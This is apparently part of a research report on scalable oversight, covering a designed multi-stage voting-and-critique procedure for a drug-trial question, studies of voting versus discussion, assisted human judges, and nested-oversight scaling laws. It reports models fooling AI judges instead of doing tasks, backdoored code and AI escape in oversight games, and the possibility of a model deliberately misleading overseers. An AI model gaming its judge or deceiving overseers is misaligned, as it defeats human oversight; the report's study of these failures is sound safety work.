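A supposition can show the judge which fact matters, but somebody still has to find that fact. A vote can't supply evidence missing from every sample's input, and a critic needs a draft to criticize. The procedure below orders the methods so that each supplies something the others lack. It is original to this report, designed for the drug-trial question, and is not a published method.

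### From nine answers to a verdict

| Stage | Input | Output | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample answers | Question, summary, results table | Nine answers with reasons | 9 |
| 2. Find what the answer turns on | The nine answers | Points of disagreement, and how much each one matters | 7 |
| 3. Retrieve evidence | The points that matter | Passages with page numbers | 1 |
| 4. Split what remains | Open questions, whole file | Quotations from 40 blocks of pages, then a draft answer | 41 |
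| 5. Attack the draft | Draft and quotations | The best objection | 1 |
| 6. Decide or abstain | Draft, objection, quotations | "Supported", "not supported" or "can't tell" | 0 |

Suppose the summary mentions that the trial put 500 patients in each group. Seven of the nine samples compare the death rates of 5% and 10% and answer that the drug lowers mortality. The other two point out that the results table covers only 400 patients on the drug and 480 on the placebo, and answer that the effect is unclear. A simple majority vote would discard those two answers.

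In stage 2, one call instead lists the points on which the samples differ. These might be whether the table leaves out patients who stopped treatment, whether the dose changed, and the patients' ages. For each point, two fresh calls then answer the question under different assumptions about that point. The estimated chance that the drug lowers mortality is 80% if the table includes the patients who stopped treatment, but 20% if it leaves them out. The other two points barely change the estimate, so the procedure drops them.

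Another call writes searches such as "withdrew" and "discontinued". These find the table showing that 100 patients stopped taking the drug, but they miss the line in the appendix, which uses neither word. They also don't show what happened to the 100 patients. Forty copies therefore read ten pages each and return the line and the follow-up note. A final call in stage 4 drafts an answer saying that the drug slightly raises mortality, because 55 patients died on the drug and 52 on the placebo. The critic objects that a difference of three deaths could easily be chance. After checking the quoted pages, the judge rules that the file doesn't support the original claim, but doesn't conclude that the drug does harm.

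If the follow-up note had been missing, the judge should have said "can't tell", because the answer depends on those deaths. The worse a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict, the more readily the judge should abstain. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad, the judge should give a verdict only when at least 90% sure.

The procedure takes 59 calls, 40 of them to read the whole file. It searches before splitting because 19 calls are enough when the search alone settles the question.

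Experiments support some of these links, but only one at a time. Jain and colleagues kept the verdicts on which most samples agreed and sent the rest to people with search results, which raised overall accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique can help a weaker judge. Stage 2 has less direct support, because Potash showed that mismatches between direct answers and supposed cases correlate with errors but didn't use suppositions to choose what to look up. In Jeong and colleagues' study, debaters gained little from writing new searches in reply to an opponent, which is a mild warning about stage 3.

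### What voting at each step can repair

A chain of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, succeeds about 37% of the time. Now suppose three independent samples vote at every step. A step goes wrong only if at least two of them do, which has a probability of at most

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

and the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.9997^{100}$, or about 97%. This takes 300 calls instead of 100. Spending the same 300 calls on three complete chains and voting only on their final answers would be far worse. Each chain is right 37% of the time, so at least two of the three are right only 30% of the time. The vote has to come before the errors build up.

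It also has to come from samples that make different mistakes. If half the errors are shared, all three samples go wrong together on 0.5% of steps, and no vote can catch that. Success then can't exceed

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

however many samples vote.

A majority isn't always the right rule, either. In stage 4, each copy looks for a line that may not be in its ten pages. If each copy overlooks the line 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will miss it 2.8% of the time. Accepting a quotation from any of the three, once a program has confirmed that it is in the file, cuts the miss rate to 0.1%. Tripling the readers would raise the total from 59 calls to 139.

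### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for splitting a task into small steps and voting on each one. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 ($2^{20}-1$) moves.

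Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, handled a single move. The model received the rules, the last move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program sampled answers until one led every other by three votes, then gave the new position to the next call, and every move it chose this way was correct.

If a sample is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong samples agree with each other, the right answer reaches a lead of $k$ votes first with probability

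$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At one error per thousand samples, roughly the observed rate for responses of normal length, taking a single sample per move would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more samples per step.

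The steps had to be tiny because two samples of a long sequence rarely match exactly. With a 1% error rate per move and the same required lead, their formula implies that assigning 100 moves to each call would cost 2.7 times as much as assigning one, and assigning 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

The puzzle suited this design unusually well. The prompt gave a complete strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each call therefore needed only the prompt, the last move and the current position. A program could also immediately check whether two answers were the same. The errors were close to independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times.

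With an error rate this low, that test rules out heavy sharing of errors but could easily miss a few unusually error-prone steps, which the full run did contain. The first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. The researchers made this less frequent by discarding responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these problems often indicated faulty reasoning. One move still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some samples mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. In the published examples, two wrong samples chose the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards, so the program counted them as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes may have helped the right answer win.

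In the drug trial, adding 20 deaths to 35 is a step of this kind, but thinking to ask about the missing patients isn't. Nobody supplies that question in advance, and its wording would differ between two samples that included it. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction between *execution* and *insight*, and their main experiment covers only execution.

In a small test on multiplication, the models also proposed ways to split each problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can improve how a problem is split as well as how each step is solved. But school textbooks teach standard ways to split multiplication problems, and most questions about a drug trial have no such standard method.

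### Separate votes or a discussion?

Stage 1 generates its nine samples independently. One could instead have the model revise each answer over a few rounds, using the reasoning behind the other answers, and then take a vote. Researchers call this *multi-agent debate*, but it is a discussion with no judge and no requirement to take opposing sides, so the results have little bearing on debate before a judge.

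Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the first answers scored 76.9% on average, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine forms of discussion. With Llama 3.1-8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%. Each discussion also used more computation than the vote, because it started from five answers and added two to five rounds of revision.

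Qwen's result depends entirely on the simple arithmetic test, though, where voting scored 99% and that form of discussion 76%. Over the other six tests, both scored about 73%. With Llama, voting stayed about two points ahead even without the arithmetic test.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with the mathematics of drawing balls from an urn. Each copy answers by drawing a ball from its own urn, in which each colour stands for a possible answer. Reading another copy's answer adds a ball of that colour. If 60% of the balls in every urn are the colour of the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers a copy reads are right, so the expected share in its urn stays at 60%, although some discussions drift towards the right answer and others away from it.

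The urn model is based on counts of answers and leaves out the arguments for them, which are the main reason to expect discussion to help. The experiments provide better evidence, where the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round. Discussion worked better when copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers, but it was still slightly less accurate than a plain vote.

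*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared discussion with voting, using the same number of responses for each. Either three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, or the model answered nine times separately and the program took a vote. Across 23 open models and four tests, single answers averaged 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the copies had to reread one another's responses. In a separate test with mixed teams, nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange.

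Mixing different models didn't give discussion an advantage either. Eighty mixed teams averaged 88.4% with discussion and 89.4% with voting alone. One type of five-member team scored 2.8 points higher with discussion on one test, but a single win in about 20 such comparisons may well be chance.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may affect other studies. In one comparison, discussion had scored 1.8 points below voting. Some transcripts were too long for the space available to the model, which then returned empty answers that the scoring program counted as wrong. When they reran those cases with more space, the difference shrank to 0.06 points.

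Lack of space also explains much of voting's advantage over discussion in *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), where everything a model reads and writes has to fit in one fixed window. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200, and each message takes 300. A model working alone has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning, but one that reads messages from four others has only 600. In 980 comparisons at different window and group sizes, voting did at least as well as discussion 93% of the time. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the comparisons and discussion in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference. For one model on grade-school mathematics, voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens and by less than one point with 6,000. The paper also mentions a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that discussion did better than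 voting when each model had its own window.

Other tests are also unfavourable or neutral. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares discussion with letting models revise their own answers alone. In its worst case, on hard arithmetic problems, a small model scored 24.7% with one answer, 20.7% after discussion and 48.3% after revising alone. Discussion also used more than twice as many tokens as revising alone. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

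Separate samples are therefore the better default for stage 1. Sampling separately also prevents a majority of seven from influencing the two samples that mention the missing patients. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a model that disagreed with two others switched to their answer in over half of cases.

### Repairing a wrong majority

Keeping the minority's reasoning is useful only if a later stage examines it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the proof about recursive models, tested a way to do this in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their program cuts each solution into steps and merges steps with similar embeddings, so the solutions form a tree with a fork wherever they diverge. At each fork, an *auditor* model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better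 branch.

In one example, three models work out how many pizzas six friends need. One adds cheese slices to pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts a seventh person who isn't eating. Voting gives the wrong answer, but each mistake is easy to see at the step where it makes the solutions diverge.

Across four systems of cooperating models and four tests, the auditor was on average 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. On grade-school mathematics, it overturned 2.7% of correct majority answers and found the right answer in 65% of cases where only a minority had it. At those rates, auditing raises accuracy if there is more than one such case for every 24 correct majority answers. The auditor used 973 tokens per question, a little over half as many as a judge that read the full solutions.

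These figures come from an auditor trained on questions with known answers, and an overseer may not have such questions. On two tests of factual questions, the trained version beat voting by 4.4 and 3.5 points, while a version that was only prompted beat it by 2.5 and 1.1.

An auditor could not have corrected most of the vote's mistakes on those tests, because none of the three models had the right answer. This was true of 83% of the voting errors on MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts, and 76% on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, 62% of the unanimous answers did not match an accepted answer, and Yang and colleagues' auditor does not change unanimous answers.

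The drug-trial procedure has the same weakness if it examines only points on which the samples differ. If all nine samples had missed the gap in the patient numbers, stage 2 would have had nothing to investigate. A sensible precaution is to add a few standard suppositions for any drug trial, including one about patients who dropped out, even when the samples agree.

When an answer depends on a calculation, a program can also check the votes before they are counted. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that vote gets extra weight. Suppose a vote that passes the check counts five times. If seven samples answer 40 and three answer 25, but only the three pass, 25 wins by 15 to 7.

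The researchers used these weighted votes as pseudo-labels to train five small models. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than after training on plain majority votes. For one of the models, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest problems in MATH-500 and from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest, where the majority answer is wrong more often.

This kind of check catches calculation errors better than misreadings of the question, because the program follows the reasoning of the solution it is checking. In the drug trial, a program would confirm that 20 deaths among 400 patients is 5%, and so give extra weight to the votes that overlooked the other 100 patients.

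## Evidence on oversight beyond human judgement

The drug trial is an invented example with a known answer, so it can't show whether any of these methods work on questions beyond human judgement. The experiments provide the most evidence on whether help makes judges more accurate, less on whether it makes them as good as experts, and the least on questions that no expert can check.

### Judges with and without help

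Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants could ask a chatbot anything before answering a multiple-choice question, but the chatbot was often wrong.

| | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY stories, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
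| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the stories, and they also did better than the chatbot alone. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. But participants improved by less than one point between the first and second halves of their work, so this feedback probably explains little of the gain.

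### What if people simply believed the model?

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues doubted that the participants had really been overseeing the chatbot. In *Confirmation bias*, they suggest that participants could have used a much simpler strategy, answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone on MMLU. With an ordinary prompt, the chatbot also scored 57%. If the person copies it on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, the total is

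$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

which is what the participants scored with its help. So the whole gain on MMLU could have come from people who never checked anything the chatbot told them.

The transcripts give this explanation some support. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so this isn't proof. The explanation doesn't fit the questions about stories, whose answers nobody could know in advance. Participants checked those answers by asking the chatbot for quotations and searching the story for them.

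A person working with copies of a model gives better answers than the model alone only while the person has knowledge that the model lacks. Once the model has learned all of it, the person adds nothing, and nobody catches the mistakes that remain.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments that used accepting every answer from the model as the baseline. The two-option questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and the model answered 75% of them correctly. In the experiment with 192 people, participants scored 55% before talking to the model. Those who then questioned it freely reached 69%, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Another group, which also read the model's arguments for both options, reached 73%. That is not clearly different from 75%, but this group did better than the first on questions the model had got wrong.

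The larger experiment gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to research GPT-4's answer online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received research questions written by the model. After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many had found nothing that contradicted it and took that as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This was partly because of the model's research questions, since experts judged that only 39% of those written for wrong answers would have steered a non-expert towards the right one.

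Google DeepMind's fact-checking system does beat this baseline. Overall accuracy was higher when people with search results checked the sentences the model was least certain about than when every model verdict was accepted. But people were more accurate than the model on those sentences even without help, so this was a sensible way to divide work between people and a model of nearly equal ability. When Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones, believing the critic would have worked about as well as asking the judge.

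### Do assisted judges match experts?

In the 2022 experiment, individual participants with a chatbot closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. These shares are approximate because the expert scores are estimates from other studies. A vote of four people came closer to the expert scores, but the four could not tell which of their answers to distrust. When the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, its answer was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

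Bowman and colleagues left out two participants who, working alone, outscored even the combined vote of the other four, who used the chatbot. Finding a better judge would have helped more than assisting the average ones, but finding one won't be possible once a model is better than every available person.

Training results also fall short of this standard. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, even at its best the trained model was less accurate than one trained on the true answers.

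### Overseers in a chain

For questions beyond every expert, researchers have to extrapolate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to expose or stop another model. As in chess, each model received a rating for its skill, with separate ratings for the two roles in each game. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

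$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so an overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies.

| Game | The overseer's task | How skill changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
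|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with hidden harmful behaviour | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improved, the escaping AI barely changed | 9.4% |

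The debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while guessing almost never wins the other games.

The last column assumes *nested scalable oversight*, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next trusted overseer. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Like IDA, the chain replaces one large jump in ability with several small ones.

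In one of the paper's examples, the target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but 300 points above it in the game, because the overseer is 200 points better at the game when general ability is equal. Direct oversight of the target succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, the overseer is 50 points behind at each of two steps. Each step succeeds about 43% of the time, and both succeed only 18% of the time. With two models in between, the overseer is slightly ahead at each of three steps and wins each 55% of the time, but it wins all three only 16% of the time, so two steps work best in this example.

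Success generally fell further as the gap grew beyond 400 points. In Backdoor Code, this was partly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, though these were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues calculated the chain results from single games and never ran a chain. The calculation also assumes that a model beaten in one game can be trusted to oversee the next, although catching a model lying in Mafia doesn't make that model honest. The models were also only playing roles assigned in a prompt. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of anyone's chance of controlling a real system. The calculation of how risk accumulates with repeated use is more dependable. Even a chain that works 99% of the time has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 uses.

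### Hidden-answer audits of AI judges

The players in those games had instructions to deceive but no training against their overseer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what such training does. A small Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the kinds of answers it had accepted, and used the true answers only for an audit. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

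Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it solved most of the problems, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap is

$$(1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

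A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore appear up to 80 percentage points more accurate than it is, and Zhou observed a gap of 74 points. Accuracy can be overestimated most on questions the model usually gets wrong, which is where an overseer most needs a reliable judge.

Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that required a unanimous verdict accepted 44% of them at first and 65% later. Training directly on the panel's verdicts made the problem worse.

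On a sample of 128 problems, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a finished solution had apparently kept it from using its own ability to solve the problems.

Committing to an answer first helps a judge with work it could do itself. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was far more capable than the model it was judging. On programming problems, writing its own solution first helped a judge with eight billion parameters but slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion, which got most of its solutions wrong. A judge who can't analyse a drug trial's file alone would gain nothing from committing to an answer first.

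### Reasoning judges and a false success

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that letting the judge reason for longer, which seems a natural defence, can also make failure harder to see. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that served as the "gold standard", and then trained other models on the small judges' scores.

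When the small judges gave scores without reasoning, the trained models' scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell while their rewards kept rising. With judges that reasoned first, both rose. But when the researchers read about 100 responses from one of these models, they found that it had learned a single trick for fooling judges and consistently used it instead of doing the tasks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this small Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

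A stronger judge would have approved the result. People noticed the problem only because the responses were plainly bad, and they might have missed a subtler trick on a harder task.

Standard tests of the judges didn't predict this either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a four-billion-parameter judge that did scored 85.9. Yet training on them moved the gold-standard scores in opposite directions. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published weaknesses of a judge a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training, though such screening can't cover weaknesses that nobody has described.

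### Judges that meet stronger models

A judge can also lose accuracy just because the models it judges have improved. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave judges one right and one wrong answer to the same olympiad-style mathematics problem, both from the same model, and asked which was better. They trained three judge models, each in three ways, on answers from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. All nine resulting judges did worse on answers from newer models that solved 42–50%, losing 0.9 to 6.2 points.

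Retraining the judges on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. But this requires knowing which answers are right, and an overseer of superhuman work wouldn't have the answer key that Singh and colleagues had. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. These losses are modest, but the older and newer models were separated by less than about a year of progress.

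### Finding mistakes without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in answers that nobody could mark. Some questions are related in a way that restricts their true answers, so if a model's answers break that restriction, at least one must be wrong. The conditional probability checks on forecasts work the same way.

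Chess programs are a good test because they already play far better than people. Nobody can say exactly how good a position is, but a beginner can see that rotating the board doesn't change either side's chances if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Fluri and colleagues gave the program Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in several orientations. For about 180 of them (0.09%), its ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In one position from a master-level game, playing the move it recommended cut its estimate of winning from 68% to zero.

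Such failures were rare, but a targeted search found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much computation per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to about seven but did not eliminate them. The researchers also checked GPT-3.5's bail decisions for consistency. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.

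A model whose answers are all correct will pass every consistency check, but so can a model whose false answers are consistent with each other. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass every chess check above. In the drug trial, one could swap the words "drug" and "placebo" throughout the file and see whether the verdict reverses. A model that overlooked the missing patients would pass this check with two wrong verdicts.

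Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but large disagreements between rewordings of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Developers may therefore learn little when a model passes a fixed set of checks it was trained to pass. A capable model could also deliberately mislead its overseer while keeping its answers consistent.

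### Proofs that no person could read

Mathematics allows a much stronger check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports further computer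 checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

Here a mathematician and an AI model settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, and computer checks established that the answer was right. For claims that can be stated formally, this is oversight beyond human judgement even in the strongest sense. A Lean checker applies fixed rules about which steps follow from which, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof is or whether its author is honest. Splitting a false argument into a thousand hard steps wouldn't hide the error, because the checker examines every step. People still have to trust the checker and its rules, and confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, though that statement is short enough to read.

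The guarantee covers only claims that someone can state formally. Lean could certify that 55 deaths among 500 patients is a higher rate than 52 among 500, but not that the hospitals recorded every death or that the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug. Someone could state these as assumptions and prove what follows, but the judge would still have to decide whether the assumptions were true and whether the proof was of the right statement.

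### Oversight or generalisation?

Paul Christiano distinguishes optimism about oversight from optimism about generalisation. Optimists about oversight expect that people with AI help will still recognise good answers as the questions get harder. Optimists about generalisation expect that a model trained on questions people can check will also give good answers to questions they can't, in which case the judge doesn't have to keep up with the model.

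Simple forms of help have had discouraging results for oversight. People who researched a model's answers did no better than if they had just accepted them, and models trained on an AI judge's approval learned to exploit that judge. Debate is somewhat more promising, since a critic kept a judge reliable for longer during training, but experiments haven't shown that debate lets a judge supervise a much more capable model that is trying to mislead it.

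Some results on generalisation are also encouraging. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often did better than the weaker model, and training on labels that were consistent with each other worked nearly as well as training on true ones, even on a task where people did little better than guessing. In both cases, the stronger model already had most of the ability it needed. However, when Singh and colleagues trained judges on older models' answers, accurate labels on this easier material didn't fully prepare the judges for harder material.

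Formal proofs could supply a vast number of reliable training verdicts without a human judge who could be fooled. A model trained on them might learn to check every step of an argument, and might then detect when patients are missing from a drug trial's data. Or it might learn only to produce proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts, and write about drug trials in whatever way readers like. Its mathematics would look the same in either case, so researchers would have to test it on drug trial files for which they already know the correct verdicts.
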